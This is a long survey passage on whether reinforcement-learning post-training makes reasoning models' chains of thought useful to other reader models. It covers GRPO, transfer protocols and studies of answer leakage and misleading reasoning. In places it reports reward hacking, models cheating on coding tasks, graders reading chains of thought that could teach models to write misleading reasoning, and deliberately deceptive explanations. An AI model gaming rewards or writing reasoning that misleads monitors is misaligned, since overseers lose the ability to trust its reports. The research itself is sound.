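# Whether reinforcement-learning post-training rewards explanations that work for new readers

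## How reasoning models are trained, and what it means for an explanation to generalise

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before giving the user a shorter final answer. The chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text, a program or another model scores it, and training makes text like the high-scoring samples more likely. On mathematics and programming tasks, the score is usually an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

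The chain of thought also serves as an explanation. Engineers read it to find errors, safety tools scan it, and developers use it to teach other models. Here, an explanation is any text meant to lead a reader to a conclusion. The writer is the model that produced the text, and a new reader is a model or person that neither wrote it nor took part in the writer's training. It is hard to judge whether outcome rewards produce explanations that work for new readers unless we know which text the rewards depend on. That text differs between training stages.

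### From a pretrained model to a reasoning model

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, a network that has learned during pretraining to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If asked for the capital of Italy, it may produce more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data. This example comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model useful.

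The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce each response token by token, including the chain of thought. This step uses no reward. For reasoning models, the example responses often come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the open Olmo 3 models, describes a fine-tuning set of about 2.3 million chains of thought written by two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training one model on another's text is called distillation, and it means that a chain of thought may well be used to train another model before any person reads it.

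The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name as a final training stage. The model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether a number matches the correct answer or code passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a minimal version. Its R1-Zero model went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, and received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for format, chiefly for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

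DeepSeek-AI tried to fix this in the released R1 model. Before the reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. During the reinforcement learning, it added a language reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This reward does apply to the explanation itself. It slightly reduced accuracy, which the developers accepted to make the reasoning more readable.

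Developers usually use training on preferences or style for everything a program cannot check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained on the reward model's scores. For R1's helpfulness score, DeepSeek-V3 replaced the human judges. It judged each pair of answers four times, and the developers averaged the verdicts. The score covered only the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek-AI used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

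The order of training stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference tuning before RLVR. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), developers first train separate specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They apply different length penalties to get longer or shorter reasoning, and have the model itself grade responses to hard-to-check tasks against rubrics. They then merge more than ten specialists into one model by distillation. The final model learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on text it generates itself, so it presumably picks up some of their writing habits too.

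Developers have also scored chains of thought by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (Redwood Research, 2026) reports that graders, which are language models that read transcripts and produce scores, had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Graders also had this access in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought directly because a model could learn to write misleading reasoning that satisfies the grader. That concern is relevant to any proposal to reward explanations for working for readers, since such a reward would deliberately score the chain of thought.

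### How GRPO turns rewards into training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train R1 and the DeepSeek-V4 specialists. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison among several attempts at the same question.

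For each question the current model samples a group of $G$ outputs, each with its own chain of thought and answer. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question and R1-Zero used 16. A checker assigns output $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move any probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

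If four outputs have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The first output might set out each step in order, while the fourth reaches the same answer through fragments, abandoned attempts and private shorthand. Both still get +1, so training reinforces the clear explanation and the opaque one equally. An outcome reward also gives every token in an output the same advantage, so the step that solved the problem is reinforced no more than a pointless detour beside it.

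It would be too quick to conclude that clarity stays where it was. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out what happens to any feature that some outputs in a group have and others lack. Let $n$ be the number of correct outputs, $k^+$ the number of correct outputs with the feature, and $k^-$ the number of incorrect outputs with it. The direction of the pressure on the feature is the sign of

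$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

In the example, one of the two correct outputs is clear. If both incorrect outputs are opaque, the expression equals ½ and training favours clear writing. If one is clear and the other opaque, it equals zero. If both are clear, it equals −½ and training pushes the model away from clear writing, even though a clear output was correct. The derivation leaves out the clipping rule and the penalty, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

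An outcome reward can therefore make clear explanations more common only if clarity tends to accompany correct answers. This is plausible because the model produces its final answer with its own chain of thought in view, so the reward favours reasoning that the model itself can use. Steps that carry real information about the problem should help other competent readers too, but shorthand that only the model can use would earn just as much reward.

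The pressure also varies across questions. When $n$ of $G$ outputs are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$. In a group of 16, a single correct output gets about +3.9. If 15 are correct, each of them gets about +0.26 and the one failure gets about −3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight on questions with nearly uniform results as one of the biases of dividing by the standard deviation. If the outputs are all correct or all wrong, every advantage from the outcome reward is zero. A better-written chain of thought therefore gets no advantage on a question that the model already answers correctly every time.

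Developers can reward individual steps of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* also tested process supervision, where a learned reward model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that follow. This can separate good steps from bad ones within the same output, but it doesn't measure whether someone else could follow them. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI gave up learned reward models for both outcomes and steps because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

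### Four ways for an explanation to be good

The question about new readers comes from *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026). Researchers had mostly asked whether a chain of thought is faithful to what goes on inside the model, but Pal, Bau and Singh asked how it affects another reader. They consider an explanation good if it is "effective at guiding a new user as the explainer intended". Their interest came partly from scientific discovery. If a model finds something that people do not know, its explanation is of little use unless it captures a pattern in the problem rather than a quirk of that model.

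An effective explanation is easy to confuse with a correct, faithful or pleasing one. An explanation is effective on new readers if they reach the writer's conclusion after reading it, even if that conclusion is wrong. It is correct if its steps are true and lead to the right answer, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. It is pleasing if readers rate it highly, for example for its clarity or the confidence it gives them.

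Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. Four writers each explain their answer; one gets 408 and the other three get 398. An editor deletes the final answer from each explanation and gives the rest to new readers.

| Explanation | What happened | The only property it has |
|---|---|---|
| "20.5² − 3.5²." | This does equal 408, but the writer had memorised the product and never used the formula. Readers dislike the text and most give up. | Correct |
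| "It ends in 8, and it must be a little under 400." | The writer really did guess 398 this way. Readers find the text sloppy and split between 378, 388 and 398. | Faithful |
| "Rounding barely changes a product, so pick friendlier numbers, multiply, and make a small correction at the end." | The writer had guessed. Readers enjoy the advice, make corrections of different sizes, and end up with different answers. | Pleasing |
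| "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58. Add." | The writer had guessed. Readers find the text curt, but they add the two numbers and get 398. | Effective on new readers |

The result in the last row depends on the reader. Someone who checks the second product will find that it is 68 and arrive at 408, so the text works only on readers who trust it. A claim that an explanation "works" needs to specify the reader and whether working means reaching the writer's answer or the right one.

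Ordinary explanations often have several of these properties at once, so it is easy to see one and assume the others. Pal and colleagues note that earlier evaluations often measured "plausibility", meaning people's preference for an explanation based on its factual correctness and logical coherence. That label combines being correct with pleasing the reader, but the third row of the table shows how a reader can be satisfied with a false explanation.

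The training stages match the four properties rather poorly. RLVR rewards a correct answer even if the explanation is wrong. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied this gap by training a small model on an artificial system of symbol-rewriting rules, where software can check every step. They rewarded properly formatted solutions that ended in the right symbol, even if the steps in between broke the rules. When they fine-tuned the model on its own successful outputs, it still produced many invalid steps. Such steps stayed rare with GRPO, which also uses the failures. An outcome reward can therefore make reasoning more valid without checking the steps, at least in a small artificial system.

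Preference training rewards pleasing text, and R1's helpfulness reward applied to the final summary, not the chain of thought. None of R1's rewards measured whether the reasoning was faithful or how it affected another reader. The language reward came closest, but it only counted words in the target language, and a text entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

### Two meanings of "generalise"

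Researchers use "generalise" in two senses when they describe explanations. In one, an explanation generalises if the chain of thought that led its writer to an answer also leads another model, or a person, to that answer. Pal and colleagues use this sense, which applies to a single piece of text, whether or not anyone trained the writer to produce it.

In the other, the writer stays the same and the task changes. A model learns to write helpful explanations for mathematics problems, and the question is whether this habit generalises to chemistry or law. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) make a claim of this type in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. They report that a model trained to write explanations for a student model produced useful teaching material in a new domain without further training.

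Explanations that generalise across subjects may not generalise across readers, and the reverse is also true. A writer trained with one student model might learn phrasing that this student can follow on every subject but no other reader can follow. A model might also produce a geometry proof that anybody can use, then lapse into shorthand on the next topic.

Habits learned in reinforcement learning can also carry over to some new cases and not at all to others. In a further experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues used GRPO to train a language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logical circuits within a length limit so tight that it had to find valid shortcuts. On test circuits with new variable names, the model applied two shortcuts required in training every time they were relevant (42 of 42 cases). It applied a closely related shortcut, which training had never required, in 7 of 9 cases, and a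 differently structured one in none of 11. The experiment tested solving rather than explaining, but it gives some reason to expect that a habit of clear writing, if training can instil one, would carry over more readily to similar tasks than to very different ones.

Pal and colleagues tested the first kind of generalisation by giving one model's chain of thought to other models. They found that RLVR made those models agree with one another more often but did not always make them more accurate. That training rewarded the model that wrote the chain of thought only for its own answers. They list changing reinforcement-learning pipelines to give models an incentive to write explanations that generalise as one direction for future work.

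## Testing an explanation by giving it to another model

Pal and colleagues test whether a chain of thought works for a new reader by putting it where the reader's own reasoning would normally go and recording the reader's answer. This is easy with reasoning models because they write their chain of thought between two markers, called thinking tags. If another model's reasoning is between the tags, the reader continues as if it had written that reasoning itself.

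A person who reads an explanation usually knows that someone else wrote it and can argue with it, but a model in this test is not told that someone else wrote it. The test therefore measures what a text leads a reader to conclude, and is weaker evidence of whether the reader would have accepted the text after examining it critically.

### The protocol

The test needs a question $x$ with a known correct answer $y$, one writer and several readers. For each question:

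1. The writer produces a chain of thought.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, deletes the sentences that state the final answer. Its instructions are to keep every other sentence word for word, in the original order, and to add nothing. Call the remaining text $z$.
3. The researchers give a reader the question and place $z$ between its thinking tags.
4. Reader $i$ gives an answer, $a_i$, and the same $z$ goes to the next reader.

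Without the deletion, a reader could score well by copying the last line. Pal and colleagues also ran the test on unedited text, which shows how much difference the deletion makes.

With $m$ readers, accuracy on a question is the share of readers who get it right, and consistency is the share of pairs of readers who give the same answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = y] \qquad\qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

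$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The scores for a benchmark are averages over all its questions. Transfer accuracy is the accuracy score when the text comes from another model.

Unlike accuracy, consistency can be measured without the correct answer $y$, so researchers can measure it on problems that nobody has solved. This is useful if the aim is scientific discovery. But without $y$, consistency scores can't be used to distinguish a shared mistake from a correct answer.

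Suppose five readers are asked for the mean arterial pressure of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 over 90. The usual formula counts the lower figure twice, so the answer is (120 + 90 + 90)/3 = 100. Without an explanation, the readers answer 100, 100, 105, 95 and 110. Two of the five are right and one of the ten possible pairs agrees, so accuracy is 0.4 and consistency is 0.1. A writer then explains that mean arterial pressure is the midpoint of the two figures. All five readers follow this explanation and answer 105, which raises consistency to 1 but lowers accuracy to 0. An explanation with the correct formula would also have had a consistency of 1.

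Pal and colleagues compare four conditions, which differ in the text between the tags. In the empty condition, there is none. In the second condition, each reader uses its own chain of thought, which it generates either by always taking the most probable next token or by sampling among the likely ones. In the transferred condition, all readers get the same writer's text. In the ensembled condition, they get a text that several models wrote together, one sentence at a time.

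To compose an ensembled text, some models act as generators and another as judge. The generators propose candidates for the next sentence in batches of three, none longer than 15 tokens. The judge does not rate them for truth or clarity. It computes how surprising each one is, using a quantity called perplexity. For a candidate $s$ with $T$ tokens, given the question $x$ and the text so far $z$, this is

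$$\operatorname{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t \mid x, z, s_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each token after seeing everything before it. A two-token candidate whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. If the second token has a probability of only 0.02, the perplexity is 10. The candidate with the lowest perplexity joins the text, the generators propose continuations of the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reasoning ends or reaches a length limit.

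The procedure should filter out phrasing that makes sense only to the model that produced it, since another model will assign such phrasing a low probability. It protects much less against errors, because the judge may assign a high probability to a common misconception, such as the midpoint rule above.

### What happened when models swapped reasoning

Pal and colleagues used five open reasoning models, which they abbreviate as NRR (1.5 billion parameters), OpenT (7 billion), OSS (20 billion), and QwQ and DAPO (32 billion each). They used 100 items from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, and 100 from Instruction Induction, a benchmark where a model has to work out a rule from examples. In one of the tasks they added, the rule is to find the word with the most vowels and count its consonants.

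Sharing an explanation raised average consistency between models from 25% to 66% on MedCalc-Bench and from 54% to 62% on Instruction Induction. On MedCalc-Bench, different models that shared an explanation agreed more often than a single model agreed with itself. When one model answered the same questions twice, once from its most probable reasoning and once from sampled reasoning, its two answers matched only 20% to about 50% of the time, depending on the model.

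Pairs of models agreed more when one of them had written the chain of thought than when neither had. A chain of thought evidently has some effects on its writer that it doesn't have on other models, so a test that counts the writer among the readers will overstate how general the explanations are.

Accuracy did not always go up. The table shows the percentage of MedCalc-Bench questions that each reader got right, with stated answers removed.

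| Text between the tags | NRR | OpenT | OSS | QwQ | DAPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| The reader's own | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| From NRR | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| From OpenT | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| From OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
| From QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| From DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 38 |

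With 100 questions, gaps of three or four points could easily be chance, but some of these are much larger. After reading OpenT's reasoning, every reader scored between 21% and 26%, close to OpenT's own 24%. NRR rose to that range from 10% with nothing to read, while OSS fell to it from 45%. OSS's reasoning raised OpenT's score from 18% to 44%. Readers tended to end up about as accurate as the writer, whether their scores rose or fell.

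These figures also imply a minimum rate of shared error. Average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench was never much above 40%, even with the answers left in. Two readers cannot both be right more often than the average reader is right, so at a consistency of 66%, two readers must have given the same wrong answer in at least roughly a quarter of all comparisons.

The ensembled texts produced more agreement than those by single writers, but hardly any extra accuracy. With answers removed, their average accuracy was between 38% and 40%, compared with 39% for the best single writer. One would expect this from a method that selects sentences for being unsurprising.

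The scores of the weakest reader, NRR, show why the deletion step was necessary. NRR got 10% right with no text, 39% with OSS's complete chain of thought, and 26% once o4-mini had removed the stated answers. Nearly half of the apparent benefit had come from answer leakage, where the reader could copy a stated answer without following the reasoning. The larger readers lost little or nothing from the deletion. Pal and colleagues went on to use the protocol to study reinforcement learning and compared its scores with people's ratings. Both uses depend on what a successful transfer measures.

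### Following the reasoning or finding the answer

A model that answers correctly after reading another model's reasoning may have followed it, copied the answer from the text, or been able to answer without it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to distinguish these cases by showing readers progressively longer prefixes of each chain of thought. Transfer utility, a score for how much weak models gain from such prefixes, is based on the same approach.

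Three stronger models acted as writers and four weaker ones as readers, making twelve pairs. Unaided, the writers solved 70% to 84% of problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions, and the readers solved 16% to 46%. The researchers cut each chain of thought into ten segments of roughly equal length, at sentence boundaries where possible. The reader saw the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole text.

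The researchers tested each prefix length in two ways. In one, they closed the thinking section and added a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is", so the reader had to answer at once. In the other, they left the section open so the reader could keep reasoning before it answered. They ran each version five times per prefix and took the majority answer.

Readers given complete chains of thought came within 0.17 percentage points of the writer's accuracy on AIME, averaged over all pairs and both versions. The average includes the smallest reader, Qwen3-0.6B, which solved only 16% of the problems by itself. Results from complete texts alone could suggest that a very small model can follow competition mathematics when a better model explains it.

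The prefixes suggest a less impressive explanation, that the readers were mostly extracting a result from the text. When the four readers had to answer at once, their accuracy on AIME stayed low until late in the text and then rose. Their curves almost overlapped, although their unaided abilities differed by a factor of nearly three. Cheng and colleagues also found that in 94.5% of the cases where the writer was right and the reader was right at least once, the reader's first correct answer came at or after the point where the correct number had appeared in the text.

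When readers could continue reasoning, the pattern reversed. 88.11% of first correct answers came before the number had appeared in the chain of thought, so copying can't explain them. This figure is also conservative, because the researchers counted an answer as leaked as soon as the right integer appeared by itself anywhere in the chain of thought. If the answer is 25 and the writer mentions 25 as a side length, the leak is recorded too early. Such errors would lower the figure for free reasoning and may have slightly raised the figure for forced answers.

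However, the explanation may not be the reason a reader answers correctly before leakage. The readers could solve some of these problems by themselves, and a reader that continues from a short prefix may just be solving the problem as it would have without the explanation. The reader's own ability is a confound in every test of this kind.

Cheng and colleagues identified 494 AIME cases where a reader failed with no prefix and first succeeded with one that did not yet contain the answer. A language model then classified what each prefix had contributed. In 235 cases it was mainly an approach, such as a useful way to set up the problem, and in 234 it was concrete progress, such as a derived equation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. In one case, the writer had only described a token-removal game in terms of winning and losing positions and given the rule that connects them, and the reader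 worked out the rest. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked by hand, so the even split is approximate. The 494 cases are the study's best evidence that part of an explanation can help a new reader reason. Some are probably luck, because a reader that samples its reasoning may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next without help.

A harder test gave much worse results. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, selected problems that a reader had solved at most once in eight attempts, then gave it an excerpt containing the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and let it continue. On the maths problems that were too hard for all ten readers tested, no reader solved more than 9.2%. When each reader was tested on the problems that were too hard for it individually, the best score was 35%. Readers did no better with excerpts from the model they were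 distilled from. Scores on coding tasks reached 47.3%, but most of those excerpts already contained the answer.

The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues' 88.11% is a share of successes, so it excludes problems the reader never solved. Li and Goyal kept only problems where the reader had almost no chance unaided, and their shared set is harder still because it contains only problems that every reader failed. Together, the results suggest that partial reasoning helps most with problems near the limit of the reader's ability, and that readers mostly need the answer for problems far beyond it.

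### Why the task changes what transfer means

Cheng and colleagues did not find the AIME pattern on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions that draw heavily on factual knowledge. There, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the writer had stated the answer. This doesn't show that the explanations were better, because the readers were drawing on what they already knew. Their scores differed before they had seen any of the writer's text and stayed in much the same order until near the end.

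Counting the first correct answer also overstates how well readers do on multiple-choice questions. A reader that made a new random guess among ten options at each of ten prefixes would be right at least once about 65% of the time. Real readers tend to repeat their guesses, so the effect is smaller, but a single early correct answer on such a question is still very weak evidence that the reader did more than guess.

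ZebraLogic puzzles ask who lives in which house, with which pet and so on, and a correct answer has to fill in the whole grid. In forced mode, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the writer had stated the complete solution. By then, an average of 82.8% of the cells had appeared, so a text may reveal most of the answer without ever stating it in full. In free mode, readers first succeeded with an average of only 37.7% of the cells in view.

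This is a problem for the deletion step in Pal and colleagues' protocol. Deleting "the answer is 408" from a multiplication leaves "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" in place, and the reader only has to add them. In a medical calculation, the edited text may still contain the right formula with the patient's numbers filled in. Deletion therefore tests whether a reader can finish an almost complete argument. Cutting a chain of thought short also removes the later steps, so it tests how much of the argument the reader needs. This difference may explain why Pal and colleagues' readers often succeeded without a stated answer, while readers who had to answer AIME problems at once rarely did.

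Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement among readers can show that a prefix is already good enough when the correct answer is unknown. In forced mode on AIME, they stopped at the first prefix where all four readers gave the same answer, and accuracy was 11.93 percentage points below the writer's. With only two readers, it was 26.95 points below. When they required all four readers to give the same answer at two successive prefixes, accuracy was 1.51 points above the writer's.

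The stricter rule worked largely because it was usually met only after the answer had leaked into the text. When four readers agreed at a single prefix, the answer had already appeared in 66.89% of cases. When their agreement lasted over two prefixes, the share was 91.67%. High consistency among forced readers on such problems is therefore a sign either that the answer is in the text or that the readers have made the same premature guess, and a good explanation should produce neither.

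### Reliable, useful and harmful transfer

So far, a transfer has counted as a success if the reader reached the right answer or agreed with other readers. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, separate three effects that these scores combine. They paired four writer models with seven readers, which were all general-purpose models without special training in reasoning. Neither model in a pair was told which model the other was, so the writer could not tailor its text to the reader.

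Their measure of reliability, verifiability, is the share of questions on which the reader arrives at the writer's conclusion. The other two measures depend on how the reader does alone. Let $Q_{\text{wrong}}$ be the questions that it gets wrong unaided and $Q_{\text{right}}$ those that it gets right. Then

$$\text{correctability} = \frac{\text{questions in } Q_{\text{wrong}} \text{ that the writer's reasoning corrects}}{|Q_{\text{wrong}}|}$$

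$$\text{deceptiveness} = \frac{\text{questions in } Q_{\text{right}} \text{ that corrupted reasoning overturns}}{|Q_{\text{right}}|}$$

For deceptiveness, the researchers ask the writer to produce a misleading version of its chain of thought. The table gives averages over all 28 pairs, in percent.

| Benchmark | Verifiability | Correctability | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.6 | 73.2 | 49.2 |
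| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 96.0 | 73.4 | 40.4 |
| ARC (science, multiple choice) | 81.9 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| CQA (common sense, multiple choice) | 80.5 | 74.0 | 29.9 |

Readers nearly always reach the writer's conclusion in arithmetic, but bad reasoning also misleads them most there. On GSM8K, readers given a corrupted explanation got wrong about half of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore warn against treating high reliability as a sign of quality.

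The lower verifiability on ARC and CQA has two possible causes, which the data cannot separate. Multiple-choice questions may leave a reader more room to settle on another plausible option, or readers may already know more of the answers and rely less on the writer's. Prior knowledge was also a confound on MMLU-Pro, where it raised scores because the target was the right answer. On ARC and CQA it would lower them, because the target is the writer's answer and a reader who already knows the answer is less likely to adopt the writer's.

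Whether an explanation was useful depended mostly on the reader. On GSM8K, correctability varied by about 50 points between readers but by only a few points between writers. The readers' rankings of the writers by helpfulness also barely agreed, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, although this measure is coarse with only four writers. Agreement was much higher, at 0.64, when writers were ranked by how reliably they conveyed their conclusions. If these results hold more widely, an explanation's helpfulness depends very little on its text.

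Harm depended more on which model wrote the text. Phi4-Reasoning was the most effective source of misleading text on every benchmark, and DeepSeek-R1 the least effective. When asked for a corrupted chain of thought, R1 often declined and returned a correct one, so its low score doesn't mean that its errors were easy to spot. Among the readers, Phi4-14B resisted misleading text best on all four benchmarks, outperforming Llama3.1-70B despite having a fifth as many parameters.

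The percentages are based on very different numbers of questions. Gemma2-2B got only 40 GSM8K questions right by itself, and Phi4-14B got 456, so there are few questions on which to measure harm to a weak reader or help to a strong one. Because the models might have seen these old benchmarks during training, the researchers also made 250 new questions in the style of each. Verifiability on the new questions was between 83.1% and 98.9%, and the other main patterns remained.

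### Controls for a sound test

Scores from models that have read an explanation mean little without scores from the same models without it, because models often agree even when they haven't seen each other's reasoning. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choice. A researcher who gave such models a shared explanation and then found 60% agreement on errors could easily make the mistake of attributing that agreement to the explanation.

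Pal and colleagues' empty condition provides this baseline, but it also prevents a reasoning model from reasoning, so a reader may do better with an explanation merely because it has some working to use. For many purposes, a fairer comparison is with the reader's own chain of thought. If the reader does equally well with that, the writer's text may have saved it some work but gave it nothing it couldn't work out itself.

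Another possibility is that any text of the right length would help, because a model can carry out extra computation while it processes more tokens. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this by taking 128 chains of thought with their answers, sorting the chains into ten groups by length, and replacing each chain with five others from the same group that belonged to different questions. The average probability of the original answer fell for every model, so some of the benefit came from the content, at least when a model reads its own text. The same swap would be easy to add to a test with new readers.

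A baseline can also show how much of an explanation is about the model that wrote it and how much is about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how a smaller model would answer a follow-up question about a passage, first without and then with an explanation of that model's earlier answer. Llama-3-8B's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same text improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage that any model could use, and the rest from Llama's particular habits. This would be disappointing in a test of faithfulness, but it is encouraging evidence that explanations can carry over to new readers.

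Leakage needs its own check, and the problem is older than reasoning models. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) introduced a score that divides explanations into those that leak the model's answer and those that don't. As *REV* (2022) describes it, one takes the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without, separately for each group, and averages the two results:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

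Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the reader's accuracy from 50% to 100%, while the other 10 leave it at 50%. The raw improvement is 45 points, but the adjusted score is 25 because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight. In the original experiments, the adjusted score did not correlate with the reader's raw accuracy, which leakage heavily influenced.

"Accuracy" here means predicting the writer's answer. *REV* contrasts the score with a related one, rationale quality, which uses the correct answer as its target and ignores leakage. Choosing between the two targets is the same as choosing between verifiability and transfer accuracy, and a test should report both. But sorting explanations into two groups is too crude for a task like ZebraLogic, where an explanation leaks the answer one cell at a time. For such a task, it is better to measure how much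 of the answer has appeared, as Cheng and colleagues did.

Testing an explanation on a single reader is not enough. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B reached the writer's conclusion on 97% of GSM8K questions but only 33% of CQA questions, while no other reader fell below 77% on CQA. A test with Mistral-7B as its only reader would have rejected explanations that worked for all the others. Adding readers helps less if they are alike, and five readers may amount to far fewer than five independent opinions. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even with different architectures. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

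Finally, a test should include wrong explanations. If a reader accepts everything, its agreement isn't evidence that the text is good. Readers differ widely in this respect. In another experiment, Li and Goyal interrupted a model's reasoning with a passage the same model had written about a different question, then let it continue. On maths problems that all 15 models had previously solved in all eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. The rate was 98.4% for Qwen3-1.7B but 33.4% for AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at maths.

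von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, were more encouraging. They disrupted models' own reasoning in seven ways, some harmless and some adversarial, and found the models generally robust. An unrelated passage or a disruption to the model's own working may be easier to get past than a complete and plausible argument for the wrong answer, which is what Aggarwal and colleagues used. It probably also matters whether the reader can go on reasoning after the error or has to answer at once. A good control would therefore use fluent, relevant reasoning with a real mistake in it and try both versions. Someone also has to check that the mistake is there, since a writer like DeepSeek-R1 may have quietly supplied a correct explanation instead.

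## What rewarding correct answers does to explanations

Researchers can use these tests to compare a model's chains of thought before and after it trains on an outcome reward. There are good arguments that this training would make the text more useful to other readers, and also that it would make the text more private.

### The case for each outcome

Rewarding correct answers may also favour steps that other readers can use, because a reasoning model needs its own text to reach the answer. Someone who works out a drug dose by writing "70 kg at 1.5 mg per kg is 105 mg" is less likely to make a mistake than someone who jumps to the answer, and the same seems to hold for models. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up of an experiment on loan decisions, adds that outcome rewards put no direct pressure on the chain of thought, so the model gains nothing by hiding how it reached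 its answer. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing, for instance whether it is about to cause harm. The "gift" in the title of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is that RLVR may improve monitorability as a by-product.

Some of what models learn this way does appear in their text. While training R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without demonstrations, DeepSeek-AI saw a sudden increase in the word "wait" where the model went back over its work. Anyone who reads such a passage can see which step the model was rechecking. The loan write-up also cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that advanced models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks usually described the trick in their chain of thought.

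The opposing argument is that the reward doesn't depend on a second reader, so the model isn't penalized for skipping a step or using a private abbreviation. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to RLVR and argues that good reasoning should remain useful to a reader other than the model that produced it.

Which argument applies probably depends on how much the model needs the text to reach its answer. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought may be informative: the model has to reason explicitly to solve the task, or it tends to disclose its reasoning even when it doesn't have to. An outcome reward should strengthen text that the model needs, but it doesn't reinforce disclosure that has no effect on the answer. Outcome rewards should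 therefore help other readers most on long calculations and least on questions the model can answer without explicit reasoning.

### Mixed languages in R1-Zero

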